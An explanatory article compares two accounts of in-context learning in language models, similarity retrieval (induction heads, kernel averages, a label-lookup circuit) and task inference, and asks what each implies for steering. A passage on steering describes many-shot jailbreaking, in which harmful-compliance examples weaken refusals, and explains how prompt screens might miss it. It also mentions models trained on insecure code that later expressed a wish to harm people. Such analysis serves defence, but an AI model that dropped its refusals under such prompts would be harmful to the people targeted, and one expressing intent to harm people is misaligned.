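# In-context learning as similarity retrieval or task inference, and what each means for steering language models

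## In-context learning and two explanations of it

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. For example, if someone types a few sorted customer comments into the prompt and adds a new one at the end, a capable model will usually sort the new one in the same way. How this works is still an open question, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models.

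A prompt of five lines is enough to show the difficulty:

```
The film kept me smiling for two hours. -> foo
The soup arrived cold. -> bar
My charger died after a week. -> bar
Our hotel room was quiet and spotless. -> foo
The hotel lift was broken all weekend. ->
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, or shot, which is a worked example with an input and an output. The last line is the query, the new input that the model must answer. A model that has picked up the pattern continues with "bar".

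"Foo" and "bar" are programmers' filler words, so their meanings don't help a model match them to praise or complaint. For this reason, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used the same two words to replace the natural labels in a set of language tasks, usually with 16 demonstrations per label. Small models lost a good deal of accuracy and the largest ones lost very little, so large models, at least, can pick up the pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt.

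Answering "bar" requires knowing that a broken lift is something people complain about and that complaints are labelled "bar" in this prompt. Training can supply the first fact but not the second, because whoever wrote the prompt chose the pairing arbitrarily (Wei and colleagues chose the opposite one). The model has to take the pairing from the four demonstrations and hold it somewhere other than the weights.

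### What the model computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A forward pass is one run of this computation, from the prompt's tokens to those probabilities. It uses the weights set by training but doesn't change them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes in its formal definition of in-context learning that the weights are frozen and only the hidden states change. These hidden states, or activations, are temporary numbers that the model computes during a forward pass. The fact that complaints get "bar" must therefore be stored in the activations, so it is lost if the user deletes the four demonstrations and starts again.

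A model's weights come from two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, including books, articles, code and forum threads. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, and describes post-training as adjusting one of those characters, the Assistant.

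Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their internal workings in the way most later work relies on. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. Some layers are feedforward blocks (often called MLPs), which process each position separately. Others consist of attention heads. An attention head scores earlier positions against the current one and copies information from those that score high. The scoring and the copying are separable, so a head could in principle select a line because it is a complaint and copy only its label.

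Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no attention, which can predict the next token only from the present one. In the foo/bar prompt the present token is the arrow, which comes before "foo" and "bar" equally often, so this model could only guess. Any explanation of the answer must therefore include attention heads that carry information forward from the demonstrations, so finding heads that attend to the demonstrations is not, by itself, evidence for either of the explanations below.

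### Looking up examples or working out the task

The term in-context learning became common with GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI presented in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model tasks purely as text, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, and never updated its weights. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several, so it had most of that ability before it saw any demonstrations. Brown and colleagues noted as a limitation that they could not tell whether the model learned new tasks from scratch at the time of use or recognised tasks it had met in training. They suspected that tasks fall on a spectrum, with translation near the recognition end and the use of made-up words near the learning end.

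The later debate has sharpened that question into rival claims about what happens between the demonstrations and the answer.

On the similarity retrieval account, the model weights the demonstrations by how closely they match the query, and their labels vote. Write $x_i$ for the sentence in demonstration $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $q$ for the query and $s$ for a similarity score. A simple version is

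$$P(\text{bar}) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=\text{bar}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s(x_i,q)}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j,q)}}$$

An attention head turns its scores into weights by the same formula, which is part of the account's appeal. Suppose the soup and the charger each get a weight of 0.40, the hotel room 0.15 and the film 0.05. Then "bar" gets 0.80, the sum of the weights for the soup and the charger. No part of this calculation represents the rule that complaints get "bar". The circuit researchers most often cite for retrieval is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it.

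On the task inference account, the model treats the demonstrations as evidence about whatever produced them, works out what that was, and applies it to the query. Here the likely source is a person sorting remarks by sentiment under two arbitrary names. With $D$ for the demonstrations and $c$ for each candidate task,

$$P(\text{bar}\mid q,D) = \sum_c P(\text{bar}\mid q,c)\,P(c\mid D)$$

If the model gives 0.9 to "complaints get bar" and 0.1 to "the labels are random", "bar" gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The demonstrations produce the 0.9 through Bayesian updating. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes this as locating a concept that the model acquired in pretraining, and notes that the pairing of inputs and labels is only part of the evidence, because the kind of sentence, the set of possible labels and the layout of the lines also help to identify the task. A candidate can also be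 a character, such as a patient teacher or a con man, when the demonstrations show how that character answers.

Both accounts give "bar", so the answer alone doesn't show which is correct. But the retrieval account depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The query contains the word "hotel", so if similarity means shared words, the closest demonstration is the one about the spotless hotel room, which is labeled "foo", and retrieval gives the wrong answer. If earlier layers have already marked each sentence as pleased or annoyed, and the head compares those marks, retrieval gives the right answer. A similarity measure that picks out exactly the feature that determines the label already does much of what task inference attributes to the inferred rule.

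Task inference also has trouble explaining how a model can do tasks that weren't among the candidates it learned in pretraining. Pretraining text presumably contains plenty of sentiment labelling but very little that uses "foo" as a label for praise. The Stanford post acknowledges a similar case, in which GPT-3 learned from demonstrations to map sports to animals and vegetables to sports, a task it is unlikely to have seen before. The post suggests that a concept can combine familiar parts, in this case a familiar classification and a swap of labels. That seems reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute, since almost any task is a combination of familiar parts.

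Researchers classify the mechanisms of in-context learning in slightly different ways. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) sorts them into attention circuits that carry out a specific operation and internal representations of the inferred task, which it calls function vectors and which are also commonly called task vectors. The attention circuits include copying and implicit gradient descent, the claim that a forward pass over demonstrations computes what a training step on them would compute. *Beyond the Black Box* similarly separates an "algorithmic camp" from a "representation camp". Implicit gradient descent doesn't fit neatly into either retrieval or inference, because it describes a procedure for fitting a rule and leaves open how to describe the result.

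### Behaviour, algorithm and circuit

Some of the disagreement arises because people are making claims at different levels of analysis. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. The first concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The second concerns the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, and the third concerns how the physical system, here the network, carries out those steps. For in-context learning, these correspond to claims about behaviour, the algorithm and the circuit.

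An explanation can be good at one level of analysis without covering the others. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, because a model trained to predict text does better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and 30 is a more common number than 29. This explanation doesn't need to identify any attention heads. They also point out that Bayesian models can be useful for understanding a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. A close fit between a Bayesian formula and a model's answers therefore supports task inference as a claim about behaviour, but gives much weaker support to any claim about the circuit.

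In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) describe a case where the levels differ. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, so to predict well the network had to adapt to the chain that generated each sequence.

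When the training set contained many different chains, the network formed an induction head. Its first layer recorded the state just before each position, and its second layer found earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieved the states that followed. This circuit performs lookup, but pooling the retrieved states gives the observed transition frequencies, and the network's predictions came close to those of a Bayesian predictor that is given the distribution the chains are drawn from and estimates the current chain from the sequence. An observer who saw only the outputs could fairly say that the network was inferring the process. When the training set contained few chains, the network eventually pooled evidence across the whole sequence into a compact representation of the current chain and used it to retrieve a transition table stored in its weights, so it performed task inference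 in its circuit as well as in its behaviour.

These are toy networks on a toy problem, and a model with dozens of layers could mix the two mechanisms or use neither in a pure form. The evidence from real language models is less complete. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models name concepts from their descriptions after a few demonstrations. From the middle layers onward, the models encode task information in a structured part of their activations and use it to answer. This structure becomes more coherent as demonstrations accumulate. The result favours task inference at the level of the algorithm, for one kind of task.

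### Why the difference matters for steering

Steering a model means changing its behaviour at the time of use, through its prompt or its activations, without retraining it. One of the older methods is to put demonstrations in the prompt. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 prompt of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant that was enough to turn a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant. In activation steering, the operator picks a direction $d$ in activation space and replaces an activation $v$ with $v + m\cdot d$, where $m$ sets the strength. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) take a task inference view of steering as a whole, arguing in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that both methods change how strongly the model believes in some concept, such as a persona.

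The two accounts imply different ways to choose demonstrations. If the model looks up similar examples, the demonstrations need to resemble the queries it will receive. It then makes sense to include one for every kind of query, since a single similar example can matter more than fifty dissimilar ones. If the model infers a task or a character, its answers depend on what the demonstrations suggest together. Even an example unlike the query then contributes, and the demonstrations can affect answers to questions unlike any of them.

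The two explanations predict different answers when a prompt full of bad medical advice ends with a question about tax. Under retrieval, the medical examples match the question poorly and should barely change the answer. Under task inference, the model would infer from the examples that the adviser is careless or means harm, and should therefore give bad tax advice too. Marks and colleagues make this second argument about training, where the effect is well documented. For example, models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm people. But training changes the weights, so separate evidence is needed to show that a prompt can have equally broad effects.

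The two explanations also have different implications for defending against many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests to weaken the model's refusals. A developer who screens prompts only for examples that resemble the final request is assuming that the retrieval explanation is right. If the model instead infers from the examples that the assistant is compliant, examples on unrelated topics could weaken its refusals just as much, and the screen would miss them.

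## Retrieval by similarity: induction heads and label lookup

The simplest kind of retrieval predicts whatever followed the current word last time. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice and "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess. Induction heads make this kind of guess. Elhage and colleagues found them in transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward blocks, and worked out from the weights how they operate.

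### How an induction head works

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, illustrate the circuit with the sequence A B C A B. After the second B the model should predict C, because C came after the first B. The difficulty is that an attention head scores each earlier position by what the residual stream holds there. At the start, the stream at C encodes C and nothing about its neighbours, so a head that searches for B would land on the first B, one place too early. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

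1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The stream at C now also records that B came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, B, with these records. The record at C matches, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability that C comes next.

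In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified two-layer network on lists of item-label pairs, each followed by a repeat of one of its items. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training can move this network's weights in only 19 directions, however large the network is. In practice, the weights moved far in three of these directions, one for each step: each label attends to the item before it, the final item attends to the label that carries a copy of that item, and the network outputs that label. These three directions were enough for the induction head to form, and it formed slightly sooner when the weights could change only in them.

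An induction head that matches single tokens helps little on the foo/bar prompt, because the arrow comes before both labels equally often. Choosing between them requires matching the sentences as well.

### Evidence from training runs and from removing heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads, including looser variants, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers, not just literal copying. They identified the heads with a narrow test on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurred, the head had to attend to the token that followed it the previous time and raise that token's probability.

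Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whereas Brown and colleagues had counted correct answers on tasks. The improvement is measured in nats, a unit of log-probability. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.7.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that in-context learning appeared suddenly in those with more than one layer. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, never gained much. This evidence is only correlational, and Olsson and colleagues note that models may be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which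 would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that contribute to the improvement.

Two interventions gave stronger evidence. The first changed the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the previous token, making a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The second removed heads from trained models. In small models without feedforward blocks, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing these heads from small models with feedforward blocks also reduced in-context learning, but the result was less clear because those blocks interact with the heads. The study did not remove heads from its large models, so in 2022 the claim about large models rested on timing, examples and analogy with small ones.

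Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, filled part of this gap by testing Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One task labelled four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters and "Bar" if they were random. With ten demonstrations, Llama scored 91.3%. When they took the 3% of heads that scored highest on an induction test and replaced their output with an average value, accuracy dropped to 51.5%, close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 79.7%. They then kept the induction heads but blocked only their attention to tokens that had come after similar ones. Accuracy fell to 58.7%, so most of the drop came from losing the induction pattern.

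Other ablation experiments show that components besides induction heads also contribute. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while a model with 3 billion was much impaired but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, removing the feedforward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head damages copying at least as much as removing the head itself.

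How important induction heads appear also depends on how in-context learning is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing induction heads does more harm to the prediction of later tokens, while accuracy on few-shot tasks depends more on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. The 2022 case for induction heads was based on the prediction of later tokens, the measure on which they matter most.

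### From exact to graded matching

An induction head can become more general if it compares meanings instead of tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave a model with 13 billion parameters lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", with the number standing for one of four combinations: month and animal, month and fruit, colour and animal, or colour and fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right combination, compared with about 25% for an even spread over the four. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and gave little attention to "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to another combination. The same head also passed the literal copying test on random tokens.

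A plausible explanation is that earlier layers give all the months similar encodings, so "January" partly matches "April". Olsson and colleagues offered a few such heads as examples and didn't test whether the model's answers depended on them. Crosbie and Shutova ran such a test on word pairs labelled "Foo" (a fruit and an animal) or "Bar" (a piece of furniture and a profession). No demonstration shared a word with the query, so "mango monkey" never appeared before "mango shark". With ten demonstrations, removing the top 3% of induction heads cut Llama's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads cut it only to 98.3%. The induction heads evidently help match categories, though the model kept some ability without them.

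### The kernel average

Once matches come in degrees, looking up one example becomes averaging over many. Statisticians have used such averages since the 1960s under the name of kernel regression. The weighted vote of the retrieval account is a special case. In the general formula, any measure of similarity $K$, called a kernel, can set the weights of the known outputs $y_i$:

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i K(q,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(q,x_i)}$$

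With $y_i=1$ for "foo" and $y_i=0$ for "bar", $\hat y$ is the share of the vote that goes to "foo".

An attention head computes an average of this form. It derives a query vector $q$ from the current position, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ from each earlier position. Keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. If the vectors $q$ and $k_i$ have $d$ entries, the head's output is

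$$\frac{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}\;v_i}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

This is the kernel average with $K(q,k)=e^{\,q\cdot k/\sqrt d}$, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes, and the values take the place of the outputs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) derives a similar result from distance. If all the vectors have length 1, then $\tfrac12\lVert k-q\rVert^2 = 1-k\cdot q$, so a Gaussian kernel, which shrinks with squared distance, satisfies

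$$e^{-\lVert k-q\rVert^2/2h^2} = e^{-1/h^2}\,e^{\,k\cdot q/h^2}$$

The factor $e^{-1/h^2}$ is the same for every example and cancels, which leaves softmax attention. The bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly weight falls off with distance. A small bandwidth gives nearly all the weight to the closest match, much as in exact lookup, and a large one weights all examples about equally.

Suppose three demonstrations have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the kernel is $e^{\text{score}}$:

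| Score | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | foo | 7.39 |
| 1 | bar | 2.72 |
| 0 | foo | 1.00 |

"Foo" gets (7.39 + 1.00) / 11.11, or about 0.755. Ten more "bar" demonstrations with a score of 0 would each add a weight of only 1, but together they would outweigh the one strong match and cut the share of "foo" to 8.39 / 21.11, or about 0.40.

The number of extra demonstrations needed to tip the vote depends on how sharply the head discriminates between close and loose matches. In this example, six extra "bar" demonstrations are enough. If all the scores double, to 4, 2 and 0, the best match has a weight of about 55, and 49 are needed. The retrieval account alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a long run of loosely related examples can override a close one.

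*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that classical kernel regression measures similarity by a fixed distance between inputs, while attention learns how to measure it. Training can therefore lead an attention head to treat a broken lift and cold soup as similar.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, looked for a weighted average of the demonstration labels inside GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a sentiment task. For each attention head, they averaged the labels, weighting each one by the head's attention to that demonstration. For the best head, this average matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each matched 63% to 84% of the answers. But the best head would score well partly because it was picked from GPT-J's 448 heads, and agreement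 doesn't show that the model uses that head.

Han and colleagues also proved a result that makes the two accounts harder to separate. If the pretraining text comes from a certain family of random processes, with one process per task, the ideal Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel average as the number of demonstrations grows, apart from an error that depends on how unusual the task is. A good fit to a kernel average is therefore compatible with task inference as a description of behaviour. They acknowledged that their account doesn't explain why models' answers change when the examples are shuffled, since a kernel average ignores order.

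### A lookup circuit for labels

In November 2026, Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the lookup from the demonstrations to the answer in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts closely resemble the foo/bar prompt at the start, with up to twelve demonstrations, two classes and mostly arbitrary labels. On that prompt, the circuit they describe would work like this:

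1. In the middle layers, about twenty writer heads attend from each label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The stream at the "bar" after the cold soup then holds both "bar" and "complaint".
2. At the final arrow, other heads work out that the sentence about the broken lift is a complaint.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety reader heads compare this class with the class at each label, attend to the labels that match, and copy them.
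4. The last layers turn what the readers have copied into a probability for "bar".

The layout is the same as an induction head's. The writers act as the previous-token head and the readers act as the induction head, but they record and match a class instead of a token.

The evidence comes mainly from activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If the prompts differ in only one respect, the change shows how much of that difference passes through the component. Gao and Gao built pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one place. They measured the output by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one.

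Two kinds of pair separate the two things that the circuit should store at each label. If someone exchanges "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the labels change but the class of each sentence stays the same. If someone replaces one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the class at that label changes but the label doesn't. For the eight most selective readers in Qwen, the effects on the margin were as follows:

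| Change to the prompt | Full effect (nats) | Through the readers' keys | Through the readers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the labels | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

These attention heads get the label's identity from the values and the sentence's class from the keys. A lookup needs this arrangement because it must search by class and return a label.

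As a control, they replaced a demonstration's sentence with a different sentence of the same class and length. The margin moved by only 0.08 nats on average, and no patch from the altered prompt moved it by more than 0.06. These results are consistent with only the sentence's class affecting the answer, but the figures are averages over many prompts, so they would also be near zero if other features of the sentence raised the margin on some prompts and lowered it on others.

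To measure how much of the effect passes through the readers, they next flipped the class of a demonstration and patched only the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow. With invented words as labels, the flip changed Qwen's margin by 1.80 nats, and the twenty readers carried 1.08 nats (60%) of that change. Twenty readers carried the whole effect in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama, while sixteen random heads carried almost nothing in either SmolLM3 or Llama. The rest of the effect in Qwen and Llama must therefore take other routes, perhaps through readers outside the twenty.

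No single reader is essential. Removing twenty of them from Qwen caused a drop of 0.74 nats, while removing the most important one caused a drop of 0.09. Part of the reason is that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so it takes at least seven to produce a margin of 1.3 nats. When Gao and Gao amplified three readers and removed the other seventeen, the three made up for only part of the drop, so the others must also carry information that the three lack.

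### When the lookup switches on, and what opposes it

Most text contains no demonstrations, and a model that copied an earlier label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found a gate that controls the lookup. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The gate depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. In Qwen, sixteen heads in the early layers detect these repeats, and later heads pool their output into a single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow.

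The gate relies on softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. A head with nothing to read must still attend to something, and these heads attend to the first position in the prompt. When no label repeated, one strong reader head put 0.91 of its attention there. Adding the gate direction by hand cut this to 0.37 and made the model more likely to give the matching label.

They also trained small transformers from scratch to find out why a gate would form. Networks never developed a gate when looking up a label always helped. When the training data made lookup useless on prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four networks that learned the task. Pretraining text presumably has the same effect on large models, because a single unfamiliar pairing in ordinary text is poor evidence of a pattern.

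Another group of heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, works against the lookup by lowering the probability of whichever label came last. Removing 24 of them from Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Without the brakes, the model favoured the most recent label, because the readers attend more to labels near the end of the prompt.

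This accounts for part of the order effect that Han and colleagues couldn't explain. The readers favour late examples and the brakes counteract this, so shuffling the demonstrations leaves the average margin unchanged. But the two effects don't cancel on each prompt, and shuffling still moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

The roles of individual heads differ between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads that score highest on a standard induction test weaken the lookup, and removing them raises the margin by about a nat. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing such heads from Llama-3-8B did great damage. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but a high score for copying random tokens doesn't show what a head does in other prompts.

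### Where the simple formula fails

Because the readers use ordinary softmax attention, Gao and Gao could write down how much attention each one should pay to the matching labels. Let $n$ of the $N$ labels match the query's class, let each matching label have a score of $L$ and each other label a score of 0, and let $c$ stand for the combined weight of everything else, including the first position. The share of attention on matching labels is then

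$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+c}$$

This is the kernel average with one extra term for attention that goes elsewhere. They fitted $L$ and $c$ for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. On prompts with only one matching label, the same constants gave median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

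The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a limit of 0.07 on the median error in advance, but the error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. For more than 90% of heads, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. One reader head, for example, put 0.18 of its attention on the matching labels when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. The heads spread a nearly fixed amount of attention over more examples, and Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

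This failure limits how well the earlier arithmetic applies to long prompts. The kernel average counts each added example at its full weight, but in these readers, attention soon stops increasing as more matching examples are added. A many-shot jailbreak can contain hundreds of examples, far more than anyone has checked the formula on, so its effect needs to be measured separately.

### Larger models and instruction-tuned models

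Gao and Gao repeated their search for heads in four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They found readers, brakes and a working gate at every size. They also used labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food", both the right way round and exchanged. Comparing the two versions splits the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows what the label words mean. When the labels are exchanged, these parts pull in opposite directions, and the margin in favour of the demonstrations is the difference between them. All figures below are in nats:

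| Weights (billions) | Follows the demonstrations | Follows word meaning | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

Both parts grow stronger with model size, but the part that follows the demonstrations grows faster. Suppression of word meaning also strengthens, from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Earlier behavioural work found that only large models follow swapped labels. In this family, at least, the same parts exist at every size and their relative strength changes, so that finding need not mean that large models have a mechanism that small ones lack.

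The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B matters more for steering, because people mostly use post-trained models. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads in the base model and tested the same heads in the tuned one. With arbitrary labels, these heads alone did at least as well as the full model. With meaningful labels, they kept 79% of the demonstration-following part of the margin, while a random set of the same size kept none. Post-training had made both parts of the margin about 2.5 times larger, so their ratio barely changed. In this one model, then, instruction tuning didn't remove the mechanism for following demonstrations.

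### How much inference the lookup already contains

Gao and Gao found no step that resembles fitting a rule, and they conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval. That is a fair description of what the readers do, but the readers search by class, which earlier layers have to infer. The retrieval account therefore fits this circuit only if similarity means more than shared wording.

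However, they first found the circuit on classes they describe as regularities of surface form. In one prompt, for example, invented words ending in "-om" took one label and words ending in "-ak" took the other. They then tested four distinctions closer to meaning: animals against food, English against Spanish, questions against statements, and good against bad experiences. With arbitrary labels, the same heads performed the lookup in all three models, although in Llama and SmolLM3 these heads alone did somewhat less well than the full model. So the circuit can match on meaning, and also on spelling where spelling defines the class.

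The circuit's ability to learn a distinction depends on whether the model already represents the classes involved. The model never learned some distinctions, such as rules about a word's third letter or about digits, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. In these cases it had no simple internal representation of the class at the arrow. When Gao and Gao wrote a class signal into the labels and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the lookup could work once it had something to match. They suggest that anyone planning a few-shot prompt could first check whether the model represents the relevant class. If it doesn't, more examples may not help.

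It is harder to explain how the model picks the right class. The complaint about the lift is also a statement, in English, about a hotel, and the model could match on any of these features. Under task inference, the demonstrations show which feature predicts the label. Retrieval could also explain the choice if the readers matched on every feature at once, because the irrelevant features would tend to favour both labels equally in a balanced prompt, and only sentiment would favour one over the other. The experiments don't decide between these explanations. The near-zero result for replacing a sentence with another of the same class fits the first, but it is an average over prompts, so it could also fit the second.

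The results also cover a narrow range of tasks. The sentences are short, the labels are almost all single tokens, and most of the tests use two classes. Gao and Gao didn't study instructions, long answers or conversations, and a character such as a careless adviser isn't a label that a head could copy from the prompt. Even for labels, they tested whether the named heads suffice by replacing other heads only at the final arrow, so the rest of the network could still build the class signals that the readers search.

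## Implicit gradient descent

Gao and Gao found nothing in their label circuit that resembles fitting a rule. Other researchers have proposed that transformers do fit rules to demonstrations, at least on some tasks, and that the fitting works like gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent computes the error on a set of examples and makes the small change to the weights that would reduce it fastest. On the implicit gradient descent account, a forward pass gives the answer that the model would have given after such a change.

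### One training step as a sum over demonstrations

The argument is clearest for linear regression, where the task is to find the $W$ in $y = Wx$ from a few pairs of numbers or vectors. The average squared error of a guess $W$ on $N$ demonstrations is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

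If $W$ starts at zero, the step gives $W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and the prediction for a query is

$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

In the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), each output is twice the input. If $\eta = 0.4$, then $W = 0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, and a query of 3 gets the answer 6.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) showed that a single attention head can compute this sum if it uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each token holds both the input and the output of one demonstration, and the last token holds the query and a zero. The head's keys and queries pick out only the inputs, so the score between a demonstration and the query is $x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. The values pick out the outputs. The head multiplies each output by its score,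 adds the results and scales the total by $\eta/N$, without the network ever containing a copy of $W$.

The formula is also a similarity-weighted sum of the known outputs, so one step of gradient descent from zero is the same calculation as retrieval. It differs from the kernel average only in that the sum isn't divided by the total weight. In the example, the demonstrations score 3 and 6 against the query and contribute 1.2 and 4.8, for a total of 6. A kernel average with the same scores would give (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) / 9, or about 3.3. An average with positive weights can't exceed the largest output in the prompt, which is 4, but the plain sum can continue the line beyond it.

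That freedom depends on the right learning rate. With $\eta = 0.2$, the same step gives $W = 1$ and an answer of 3. With $\eta = 0.4$ and the demonstrations (1, 2) and (3, 6), it gives $W = 4$ and an answer of 12. A head with a fixed $\eta$ therefore works well only on inputs about as large as those it was trained on.

The two accounts differ when several layers each take a gradient step. Suppose $\eta = 0.2$ with the original demonstrations. The first layer gives $W = 1$, which leaves errors of 1 and 2 on the two outputs. The second layer applies the same formula to these errors and adds 0.5 to $W$, and the third adds 0.25. The answers to the query after each layer are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and further layers would bring them closer to 6. Simple retrieval takes a weighted combination of the labels at every stage, whereas the later layers here weight the errors left by earlier ones. For this reason,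 von Oswald and colleagues accept that one layer performs kernel smoothing but consider that description too limited for deeper networks.

### What small networks learn

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and ten demonstrations, drawing a new $W$ for every task. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. After a rescaling, its weights also matched the construction, and a layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones did equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. This is strong evidence that training finds the construction, because the comparison covers the weights as well as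 the answers.

Networks with more layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

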